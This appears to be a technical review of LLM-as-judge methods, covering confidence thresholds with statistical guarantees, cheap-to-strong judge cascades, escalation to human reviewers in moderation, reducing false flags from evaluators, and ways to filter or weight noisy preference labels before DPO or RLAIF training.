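A calibration correction fitted on one task often fails on another, so anyone who routes cases by confidence needs a threshold that works even if the judge's reported confidence is inaccurate. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set one using a few hundred human verdicts. The user chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people. The method then looks for a confidence level above which the judge meets that target, and the judge abstains on cases below it.

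Treating a judge's confidence as the probability that it agrees with people works badly. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, Jung and colleagues accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 0.85. The accepted verdicts matched people's choices at least 85% of the time in only one of 1,000 runs.

### Testing a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

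1. Collect a calibration set of cases with human verdicts, drawn at random from the cases the judge will face. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
2. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from strict to lenient.
3. At each threshold $\lambda$, count the verdicts the judge would give, $n$, and how many of them disagree with people, $k$.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
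5. Stop at the first threshold where the bound exceeds the permitted rate $\alpha$, and use the threshold before it.

The bound is the highest true rate at which so few disagreements would still turn up with probability $\delta$:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

For example, take $\alpha = 0.15$, $\delta = 0.10$ and 500 calibration cases.

| Threshold | Verdicts given | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
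|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 9.4% | pass |
| 0.90 | 100 | 8 | 8.0% | 12.7% | pass |
| 0.80 | 200 | 22 | 11.0% | 14.4% | pass |
| 0.70 | 300 | 39 | 13.0% | 15.8% | fail |

The method picks a threshold of 0.80, at which the judge gives a verdict on 40% of cases. At 0.70, the observed rate is below 15%, but the true rate could easily be above 15%. A team that looked only at observed rates would have chosen 0.70 or lower.

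Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that one passes by luck. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by stopping at the first failure. The first threshold on the list whose true disagreement rate is above 15% has at most a 10% chance of passing, and if it fails, the procedure never tests the thresholds after it. So at least 90% of calibration sets lead to a threshold that meets the target. This holds even if the confidence is uncalibrated or uninformative, but with an uninformative signal, the test usually fails early and the judge abstains on nearly everything.

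The guarantee covers the average over all accepted cases. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of chat questions and 60% of mathematics questions can meet an 85% target if most of the cases it accepts are chat questions.

### Simulated annotators and the cascade

The judge can decide more cases when its confidence ranks them better. GPT-4's token probability was a poor measure of confidence on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, with an ECE of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.642. Jung and colleagues replaced it with their Simulated Annotators method. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five example verdicts from a different human annotator, and average each answer's probability across the prompts. The larger average is the confidence. If the verdict changes with the examples, the confidence moves towards 0.5.

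On AlpacaEval, this lowered GPT-4's ECE to 0.095 and raised its AUROC to 0.723. A control experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts, and little from imitating particular people. When the example verdicts had random labels, ECE was 0.113 and AUROC 0.705, so about 85% of the gain in calibration and almost 80% of the gain in ranking came without any real preferences in the prompt. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, random labels again gave most of the gain in calibration but almost none of the smaller gain in ranking.

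The full method is a cascade of three judges, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. These models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date, but the test applies to any judge. Each judge has its own threshold, tested only on the calibration cases that the cheaper judges left undecided. The method splits the 10% failure allowance equally among the three tests, so the chance that any of them gives a wrong result is at most 10%. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays under 15% if all three rates are under 15%.

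The results on Chatbot Arena with an 85% target were as follows.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, confidence of at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set on the observed rate | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the threshold test | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but that figure understates the cascade's cost because GPT-4 also read every pair on which it abstained. Mistral-7B settled about 15% of all pairs and GPT-3.5 about 37%, which left 48% for GPT-4. GPT-4 gave a verdict on 11% of all pairs and abstained on 37%.

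The cost also depends on the number of simulated annotators. With one, the cascade cost 0.655 times as much as a single GPT-4 pass over all the pairs and covered 60.9% of them. With five, it cost 2.85 times as much as that pass and covered 63.2%. The five-annotator cascade saves money only compared with running GPT-4 five times on every pair. For most purposes, 2.3 points of coverage wouldn't justify paying more than four times as much.

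A lower target makes cheap judges far more useful. At 80% agreement, slightly more than GPT-4 achieved alone, a cascade with one simulated annotator covered 77.6% of pairs at 21.5% of GPT-4's cost. Another cascade without GPT-4 covered 68.3% at 12.6% of the cost.

Jung and colleagues also checked which cases the cascade left undecided. They collected three to five new human verdicts on each of 600 pairs and measured the share of annotators who chose the majority's answer. With the target set at 90%, this share averaged 0.815 for undecided cases and 0.902 for accepted ones. Small panels inflate this share. With three annotators, it would average 0.75 even if the population were evenly split. If every pair had three annotators, 0.815 would correspond to a population split of about 76 to 24, and 0.902 to about 89 to 11. So people disagreed more about the undecided cases, but most of those cases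 still had an answer that people clearly preferred and that a better judge could have found.

The threshold still worked when the calibration pairs came from one group of chatbots and the test pairs from another. At the 85% target, 91% of runs still succeeded, though coverage fell to 55.4%. Both groups answered the same kind of users on the same website, so this was a milder change than moving from chat to mathematics.

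### Later signals and guarantees

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changed both the signal and the guarantee. Its signal is the token probability averaged over both orders of the answers and converted to entropy, a conversion that doesn't affect the ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts, this signal gave Qwen2.5-14B an AUROC of 0.777 with two passes, compared with 0.600 for Simulated Annotators with five. Stated confidence was no better than chance for any of the four judges, all open models from 2024.

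Their guarantee is an average over calibration sets, where Jung and colleagues promise success on at least 90% of them. With $E$ equal to 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, a threshold qualifies if the verdicts it accepts on the calibration set satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} (E - \alpha) \le -1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$ and 100 accepted verdicts, the rule allows 9 errors, while the binomial test with $\delta = 0.10$ allows 5. The looser rule accepts more cases but protects the user less against an unlucky calibration set.

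At a 10% error limit, the average error rate over 1,000 random splits was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark in the main results. With an average that close to the limit, many individual splits must have gone over it. Coverage varied much more:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 98% | 55% |
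| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

At a 5% limit on MT-Bench, coverage dropped to 2% for the smallest Qwen model and 7% for Llama.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than stated. Suppose the error limit is 10% and a judge is wrong on 12% of cases at every confidence level, so no threshold can meet the limit. The rule is still satisfied whenever the ten most confident calibration verdicts are all right, which has a 28% chance. The system then accepts some new verdicts, and 12% of them are wrong. The proof treats new cases as interchangeable with the calibration cases, but the threshold was fitted only to the calibration cases. With 1,000 calibration cases and an informative signal, as in these experiments, the effect was too small to notice. With a small calibration set or a weak signal, the binomial test is safer.

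In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) kept the threshold test but trained a better confidence signal for it. They showed the judge many subsets of the annotators' example verdicts and recorded its probability each time. A small neural network turned these probabilities into one confidence score. They trained the network on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it disagreed, and penalised it unless the first scored higher by some margin. A wide margin should make the ranking more reliable on new cases but is harder to achieve, so the procedure adjusts the margin during training.

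The ranking improved on all four datasets. With Llama-3-70B as the judge on AlpacaEval, AUROC rose from 0.616 for Simulated Annotators to 0.705. The method as described takes a lot of computation, because five annotators with five examples each give 155 subsets, and the judge runs on all of them for every case. It also needs about 3,000 additional training examples per dataset.

The next table gives results for a cascade of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B with an 85% target.

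| Dataset | Simulated Annotators: coverage | Simulated Annotators: runs that met the target | Learned signal: coverage | Learned signal: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 34% | 91% | 38% | 95% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52% | 90% | 56% | 93% |
| TL;DR | 46% | 74% | 48% | 79% |
| HH-RLHF | 31% | 47% | 37% | 52% |

HH-RLHF consists of human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Jin and colleagues argue that the older method fails because higher confidence doesn't always go with higher agreement. That can't explain these failures, because fixed-sequence testing should succeed in about 90% of runs even if agreement rises and falls with confidence. A poor signal should only reduce coverage, yet with token probabilities as the signal, the cascade accepted 59% of HH-RLHF pairs and never met the target. The calibration cases may have differed from the test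 cases, or the test may not have run as described. Until someone finds the cause, the success rates on TL;DR and HH-RLHF are a reason to check any guaranteed threshold on fresh labels.

### A cheap first judge and a strong second one

Li and colleagues tested routing with much newer models, using JEV as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the second. JEV cost \$0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost \$12.18. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and its average probability across the two was used as the confidence. When the confidence fell below the threshold, GPT-6 judged the pair without access to JEV's verdict.

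They chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and fixed it before looking at the results on another 1,610. The cascade escalated 31% of those pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's errors. It was right on 93.4% of all pairs, 0.9 percentage points more than GPT-6 alone (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7), at 41% of GPT-6's fee.

| | RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | JudgeBench (270 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% |
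| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Cascade | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| Pairs escalated | 25% | 65% |
| Fee, relative to GPT-6 | 27% | 67% |

The evidence for the cascade's saving is stronger than the evidence for its gain in accuracy. The cascade beat GPT-6 only on RewardBench, and errors in that benchmark's labels may account for some of the lead. In a subset of 400 RewardBench pairs, a researcher who couldn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed the pairs where JEV's or GPT-6's choice differed from the label. Where the two judges disagreed with each other, the researcher sided with GPT-6 on 17 pairs and JEV on 5, and was undecided on 7.

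The cascade's saving also depends on which judge it is compared with. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 on the study's 4,850 public judgments at half the fee, so switching to it outright would have saved nearly as much as the cascade did. Using JEV first and GPT-5.6 Sol second gave 91.2% accuracy on those judgments, compared with 90.0% for GPT-6, at 17% of GPT-6's fee. The researchers calculated that result afterwards, without a threshold fixed in advance.

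Repeating the experiment with other first judges shows how much the quality of the first judge's confidence matters. Each row uses GPT-6 as the second judge and a threshold chosen by the same rule on the same 96 pairs.

| First judge | RewardBench: accepted | Change from GPT-6 | Fee | JudgeBench: accepted | Change from GPT-6 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 75% | +1.27 | 27% | 35% | −0.74 | 67% |
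| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | −0.07 | 62% | 8% | −0.74 | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | +1.19 | 16% | 63% | −7.41 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | +0.45 | 14% | 80% | −4.44 | 31% |

Routing from GPT-4.1 mini kept GPT-6's accuracy, but GPT-4.1 mini's confidence was so uninformative that almost every JudgeBench pair had to go to GPT-6. GPT-OSS and Gemini 3 Flash saved more but lost four to seven points on JudgeBench. In single calls on JudgeBench, Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as JEV (76.0% against 78.6%), so most of the difference between them in routing comes from their confidence and the thresholds derived from it.

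### How many labels a threshold needs

Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set these thresholds came from JudgeBench. The rule was based only on the observed loss, and selected the most lenient threshold at which the cascade was at most two points worse than the second judge. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, this threshold was 0.7, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. In simulations of this rule, the loss exceeded the two-point limit in 40 to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels used.

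Li and colleagues therefore recommend a lower confidence bound. For each labelled pair, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the second judge is right and 0 otherwise. A threshold qualifies if

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02,$$

where $\bar d$ is the average of $d$, $s_d$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of pairs. On 100 pairs from PPE Correctness, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points, which satisfies the simpler rule. Its lower bound was −4.3 points, so the stricter rule moved on to 0.95, which lost nothing. In the simulations, 96 labels with this rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points to about 5%. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to 0.6%.

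This rule protects accuracy relative to the second judge, whereas the test from Jung and colleagues protects agreement with people. If the second judge is poor, the cascade can satisfy the rule and still be poor.

Li and colleagues then ran the procedure live on two sets of pairs that JEV hadn't judged before, both chosen because JEV is weak on such questions.

| | PPE Correctness (400 pairs) | JudgeBench, answers by Claude (170 pairs) |
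|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| JEV alone | 78.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-6 alone | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| Cascade | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| Pairs escalated | 68% | 89% |
| Fee, relative to GPT-6 | 69% | 91% |

Over both sets, the cascade escalated 74% of pairs, matched GPT-6's accuracy and saved a quarter of its fee. It was hardly any faster, with a median time of 1.87 seconds per pair against 1.91 for GPT-6. The frozen threshold of 0.9 would have saved 38% of the fee but lost 0.5 points of accuracy, a trade some users would prefer. Using the 100 labels per set made the cascade more cautious, which removes much of the saving on difficult material.

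Local labels are needed because the same confidence threshold can give different error rates on different datasets. When JEV's confidence was 0.9 or more, it was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Rescaling its confidence with temperatures fitted on a small pilot set improved the probabilities on HaluEval, a test of whether answers contain made-up claims, but made them worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

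### Confident errors that judges share

A cascade never rechecks a confident verdict, so it fails where the first judge is confidently wrong. Misleading style can cause JEV to make such errors. RM-Bench presents each right and wrong answer in several writing styles. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately, JEV was right 76.6% of the time and GPT-6 90.1%. The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.76 on these pairs, against 0.84 when the styles matched. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the cascade scored a point below GPT-6. It matched GPT-6 only at a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 76% of the pairs.

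Routing failed on free prose with no reference text to check it against. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of 200 such answers, and its AUROC was 0.498, about chance. A stronger judge would not have helped much, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on only 56.0%, with an average confidence of 0.96.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether other judges repeat JEV's confident errors. They compared JEV and a similar model, Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models made 5,003 judgments of single criteria, such as how fluent an essay is, on seven benchmarks with human ratings. The judgments were divided into nine panels, seven of which use mostly graded scales. From each of those seven, the researchers took the 12 wrong verdicts on which JEV was most confident, 84 in all. The three other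 judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96%) repeated JEV's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's confident errors, the other judges repeated 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

The researchers then replayed the recorded verdicts as cascades. With JEV as the first judge and a threshold chosen on half the data, the cascade beat the best single judge by at most 1.5 points and was less accurate on six of the nine panels. Even a threshold chosen with knowledge of the answers gained at most 2.0 points, or 2.7 when the other judges read the whole rubric at once or reasoned for longer. Using more expensive models as the second judge made little difference. On seven panels, however, a cascade that matched the best LLM judge cost less than half as much.

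These results look less favorable than those of Li and colleagues mainly because the second judges were weaker relative to JEV. The low-priced judges were significantly more accurate than JEV in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another four. But GPT-6 was much better than JEV on mathematics, code and logic, where a judge has to work out the answer.

The two studies agree on confident errors. Li and colleagues report that JEV gave 2,332 verdicts with a confidence of 1 and that 97.8% of them were right, which implies about 51 errors. JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of these cases, so GPT-6 made nearly all the same errors. GPT-6's advantage came from the cases where JEV's confidence was low, which are the ones a cascade escalates.

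Some of the shared errors are probably not errors. On the panels with several raters per case, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed, so JEV's answer had some human support. A researcher checked 26 HaluEval answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had misjudged according to the benchmark, and found that the evidence did not support the benchmark's label on 24 of them. But the judges also repeated errors on cases where all the raters agreed, and they graded most panels more harshly than people did.

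A stronger LLM judge can't be relied on to catch errors of this kind, and sending only low-confidence cases to people won't catch them either. People would have to check a random sample of the accepted verdicts as well.

### Sending moderation cases to people

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposed several ways to combine LLMs with human review in content moderation. An LLM can remove clearly harmless posts from a queue before people see it, or move urgent ones to the front. A person and an LLM can also rate the same post, and if the LLM confidently disagrees, more people review it. This last design saves no labor, since a person still reads every post. But it lets people catch the model's confident errors, which they would miss if they saw only the cases the model was unsure about.

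Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe a system developed at Zefr, a company that checks online content for advertisers. An LLM decides whether a post breaks a given rule, and a much simpler regression model estimates the chance that the LLM is right. The regression uses the LLM's token probabilities, its stated confidence and two warning labels that the LLM can return in place of yes or no. One label means that evidence is missing, for example because a video has no transcript, and the other means that the rule doesn't cover the case. Posts with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the rules prompt a change to the policy, because reviewing a single post doesn't fix a vague rule. A single confidence score couldn't separate these two kinds of case.

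The system sends a post to a person when the estimated chance that the LLM is right falls below a threshold chosen to minimise cost. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an uncaught error. If reviewers are always right, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 64%. Few posts will be that doubtful, because the LLMs were right on roughly 80 to 90% of the posts in one of the two test sets.

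But the published cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It adds the full cost of an error when the system misses one and subtracts that cost when a reviewer catches one. Under this formula, a review appears worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 32%. A threshold tuned this way sends people many posts that cost more to review than the review saves, and savings calculated from the formula are too large. The comparison of confidence signals may still be useful, because the same formula applies to all of them.

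### Fewer flags at MagicSchool

LLM judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, were flagging far more outputs than its analysts could usefully read. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second LLM failed to confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures flagged over six months. In one incident, a vendor's update to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product's outputs had not become less accurate.

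The company runs 21 of these judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as bias, excessive praise or a truncated answer. The team chose a model for each judge separately and rewrote the instructions so that only clear failures count. For 16 of the 21, it now runs the same judge three to five times and flags an output only if every run fails it. It stops at the first passing verdict, so most outputs need only one or two calls. Outputs with mixed verdicts go into a separate, low-priority record.

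This reverses routing by confidence, because people see the cases on which the judge is most consistent. It makes sense when the aim is to find product faults and most flags are false, but it misses more real failures. If a single run catches a real failure 90% of the time and the runs are independent, all five runs catch it only 59% of the time.

Rohlfs and colleagues measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

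| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |

They also wrote 570 examples of severe failures, and the new versions caught all of them. The old versions caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the evaluator. The evaluator with the fewest examples had only 12, and a perfect score on 12 examples is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%.

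An improvement this large is hard to explain as chance, and the analysts' workload clearly fell. All three changes happened together, so it is unclear which one caused the improvement. Two evaluators, for truncated and malformed answers, found 30 of the 43 confirmed failures, and both run their judge only once. Repeated runs therefore can't have been responsible for most of the true flags that remain, though they may have removed many false ones. Another evaluator, which checks whether an answer covers every part of a request, raised 20 flags, all false. The other 18 evaluators together raised 38 flags, of which 13 were real.

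The team also used the test cases to choose among configurations, preferring those that flagged less, and then reported results on the same cases. This makes the final figures somewhat better than they would be on new cases. Some of the models that helped write the severe failures also serve as judges, and they may recognise those failures more easily than failures from real use. Nobody compared the evaluators' verdicts with independent human labels.

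A controlled comparison would be fairly easy because the evaluators work offline and their verdicts don't affect students. The company could run the old and new versions on the same real outputs, along with versions that each include only one of the three changes. Reviewers who didn't know which version had raised a flag could label the flags and a random sample of unflagged outputs. The unflagged sample would take the most work. If one unflagged output in 1,000 contained a real failure, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

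## Filtering and weighting preference labels before training

Developers who train on a judge's labels can't have a person check every doubtful one, so they need a rule for using or discarding them. Liu and colleagues warn that an overconfident judge can distort the training objective in RLAIF.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper that introduced RLAIF, trained a reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model-made comparisons for harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the labelling model read a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles picked at random. Its probabilities for the answers "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to one, became soft labels. These gave much better results than labels rounded to 0 or 1. The researchers suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and on a set of test questions the labelling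 model's probabilities did roughly match its accuracy.

They also had the labelling model reason step by step before answering. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, so the answer token only repeated that choice, and its probability was close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping them to 40–60% helped more, so the main results use the narrower range.

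Clamping doesn't restore the information that the reasoning removed. If nearly every raw label is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, and a pair that the judge barely decided still counts as much as an obvious one. Clamping does reduce the target reward gap, from 4.6 for a label of 0.99 to 0.41 for a label of 0.6. The improvement suggests that extreme labels do harm, but it doesn't show that 0.6 was close to the judge's real accuracy. The researchers compared the clamped versions by reading outputs and gave no scores.

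Lee and colleagues combined reasoning with soft labels. They first had the labelling model write its reasons, then included those reasons in a second prompt that ended where the answer should go. They took the label from the probabilities of the answer tokens, averaged over both orders of the responses. For example, if the judge gives response A 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the label is 0.6. When the order sways the judge, averaging therefore produces a weaker label than a single pass would.

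Averaging the probabilities from several sampled chains of reasoning can also restore soft labels. Lee and colleagues tried this, and the labels agreed with people less often. But they rounded each label to a winner before measuring agreement, so the result doesn't show whether averaging improved calibration.

Label accuracy mattered less than one might expect. On summaries, the paper's largest labelling model agreed with people 78.0% of the time and its smallest 62.7%. By the sample-size formula for flipped labels, each of the smallest model's labels was worth about a fifth as much as one of the largest model's. Yet human raters preferred the model trained on the smallest model's labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the largest model's labels. The difference wasn't statistically significant. There were probably enough labels for many of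 the errors to average out.

### One doubtful pair under four treatments

A developer can drop a doubtful pair, flip its label, give it less weight or replace the label with a probability. Suppose an annotator marked response A as better, but a calibrated judge gives B a 70% chance of being preferred. The table shows the slope of the DPO loss with respect to the reward margin, which measures how strongly training on this pair alone would change the margin.

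| Treatment | Push when the model gives B 50% | Push when the model gives B 70% | Where the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label as it is | 0.50 towards A | 0.70 towards A | never |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | – |
| Flip the label | 0.50 towards B | 0.30 towards B | never |
| Keep the label with a weight of 0.3 | 0.15 towards A | 0.21 towards A | never |
| Soft label of 0.7 for B | 0.20 towards B | 0 | at 70% for B |

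The soft label gives the same push as the average of 100 annotators, 70 of whom choose B. Flipping the label pushes the model towards B two and a half times as hard at the start and never stops. Down-weighting keeps pushing towards A, which is probably wrong, so it makes sense only for labels that are more likely right than wrong. If the judge were overconfident and gave B 0.95, dropping and flipping would work as before, but the soft label would train the model towards 95%, and the weight on the annotator's label would fall to 0.05.

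Down-weighting has another limit when many similar pairs carry noisy labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out where the margin settles. If a share $q$ of the labels favour A, and labels for A and B have weights $g^+$ and $g^-$, the margin is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g^+}{g^-}.$$

If both weights are equal, the second term is zero, so giving a whole group of doubtful pairs less weight reduces their influence on the rest of the network but doesn't change the preference the model learns from them. Correcting for label noise requires a weight that depends on which response the label favours. For example, if 90% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped, 74% of the labels favour A and the margin settles at 1.05 instead of 2.20. To restore the correct margin, labels for A need 3.2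 times the weight of labels for B.

Qu and colleagues train a small network to set such weights without clean labels. The weights are chosen to keep the model's preferences the same when the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. The method beat several versions of DPO on summaries and dialogue with randomly flipped labels, with larger gains at medium and high noise rates. A model can give the same wrong answer to both wordings, so the check is better suited to random errors than to shared biases.

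*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes a loss that falls between down-weighting and a soft label. With $\hat p$ for the judge's probability that its preferred response is better and $m$ for the margin in favour of that response, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\,m\big).$$

For the pair above, $2\hat p - 1$ is 0.4. The push towards B starts at 0.20, as with the soft label, but it is still 0.17 when the model gives B 70%, and it never reaches zero. A pair at 50/50 has no effect, whereas an ordinary soft label of 0.5 pulls the margin back to zero.

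The argument for the geometric loss is that people usually want a model's best answer, not a faithful copy of how preferences are spread. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, ordinary soft labels reproduced the training distribution and left the most likely action in a low-reward region, while the geometric loss moved it to a high-reward one. The paper also reports consistent gains over binary labels on summaries, dialogue and planning, using soft labels from Google's PaLM 2. The gains were largest where most labels were only moderately confident, and ordinary soft labels did poorly there. A calibrated probability can therefore help little if the loss uses it poorly. Ordinary soft labels are still the better choice for a reward model meant to reproduce how people split, because the geometric loss has no finite target.

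### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) ran the broadest comparison of dropping and flipping. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, covers 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the preferred responses, trained it with DPO on the pairs, and had a separate reward model score its answers. The table gives the average score for some of the methods.

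| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: drop | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| At least four of six reward models disagree: drop | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| At least four of six reward models disagree: flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
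| All six reward models disagree: drop | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Dropping the pairs flagged by a majority vote of six reward models scored highest on all four datasets. Dropping pairs also beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so flipping the label doesn't help.

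The GPT-4o results come from filtering by agreement with the preference label rather than by calibrated confidence. GPT-4o scored both responses from 1 to 10, and the method dropped the pair whenever the rejected response scored higher, whether the scores were 7 to 6 or 9 to 2. GPT-4o gave no confidence estimate. The method also showed it each pair in only one order, so position bias may have caused some of the disagreements. Dropping only pairs with a large, calibrated disagreement might have worked better on HelpSteer2.

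The comparison also doesn't show that six judges are better than one, because the six were specialised reward models near the top of a leaderboard, and Yeh and Li didn't test any of them alone. They suggest that the panel does better because it removes pairs where both responses are harmful, on which a single judge has to guess. But if the six models also guessed, the panel would remove only 34% of these pairs, because at least four models have to vote against the label, while the single judge would remove about half.

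Removing only the pairs whose labels all six models disputed roughly halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the share of votes were a good measure of confidence that a label is wrong, these labels would be the most likely errors, and removing them should have brought some of the benefit of the majority vote. Two other reward models also scored the resulting model below the one trained on uncleaned data, so the lower score isn't specific to the original scoring model.

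Some of these differences may be chance. When Yeh and Li removed the HelpSteer2 pairs with the smallest reward gap, the score fell from 6.51 to 5.66 at a removal rate of 10% and returned to 6.53 at 20%. It seems unlikely that removing the second tenth of the pairs undid damage from removing the first. GPT-4o filtering has the same score of 5.657 on this dataset, which could be a copying error, but two other reward models also rated that model below the one trained without cleaning. The majority vote's gain on HelpSteer2 is only 0.33, smaller than either of these changes.

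Its gains on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF are much more convincing. Dropping pairs by majority vote raised the score in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight training algorithms and four datasets. With four other base models, it raised the score in 11 of 16 cases, and all five declines were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

UltraFeedback is the closest of the four datasets to RLAIF, because GPT-4 produced its labels. Only three of the 13 methods did better than no cleaning on it, and the largest gain was 0.14. This may be because other models make the same errors as GPT-4, so a vote among models would miss them, or because there were fewer errors to find.

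The last row of the table suggests that cleaning can help without removing wrong labels. That method ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts to which a tagging model gave the most tags, a rough sign of complexity. On Anthropic-HH it kept less than 4% of the data and still beat no cleaning. Each run made one pass through its data, so this model trained for about 27 times fewer steps, which could explain part of the gain. A run on randomly chosen pairs would separate the two effects, but it wasn't among the 13 methods.

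### Weights from the model in training

Removal treats every flagged label alike. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimate the probability that each label is right and update it throughout training. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the labelled preference, and $\eta$ the estimated share of the annotator's labels that are right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this label is right is

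$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

The method trains on $w$ as a soft label, then moves each annotator's $\eta$ towards the average $w$ of their labels. The numbers below use $\eta = 0.9$.

| Model's probability for the label | Weight $w$ | Push towards the label | Push in plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
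| 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

Plain DPO trains hardest on the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, while RE-PO gives those labels less weight. When $\eta$ is above one half, $w$ is always greater than $p$, so a very low weight weakens the update towards the recorded label but does not reverse it, as Cao and colleagues suggest it does. At each step, RE-PO's loss has the same slope as the loss from Xu, Ye and colleagues with a flip rate of $1-\eta$.

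The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. Label smoothing gives every label the same soft value.

| Training loss | Mistral-7B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
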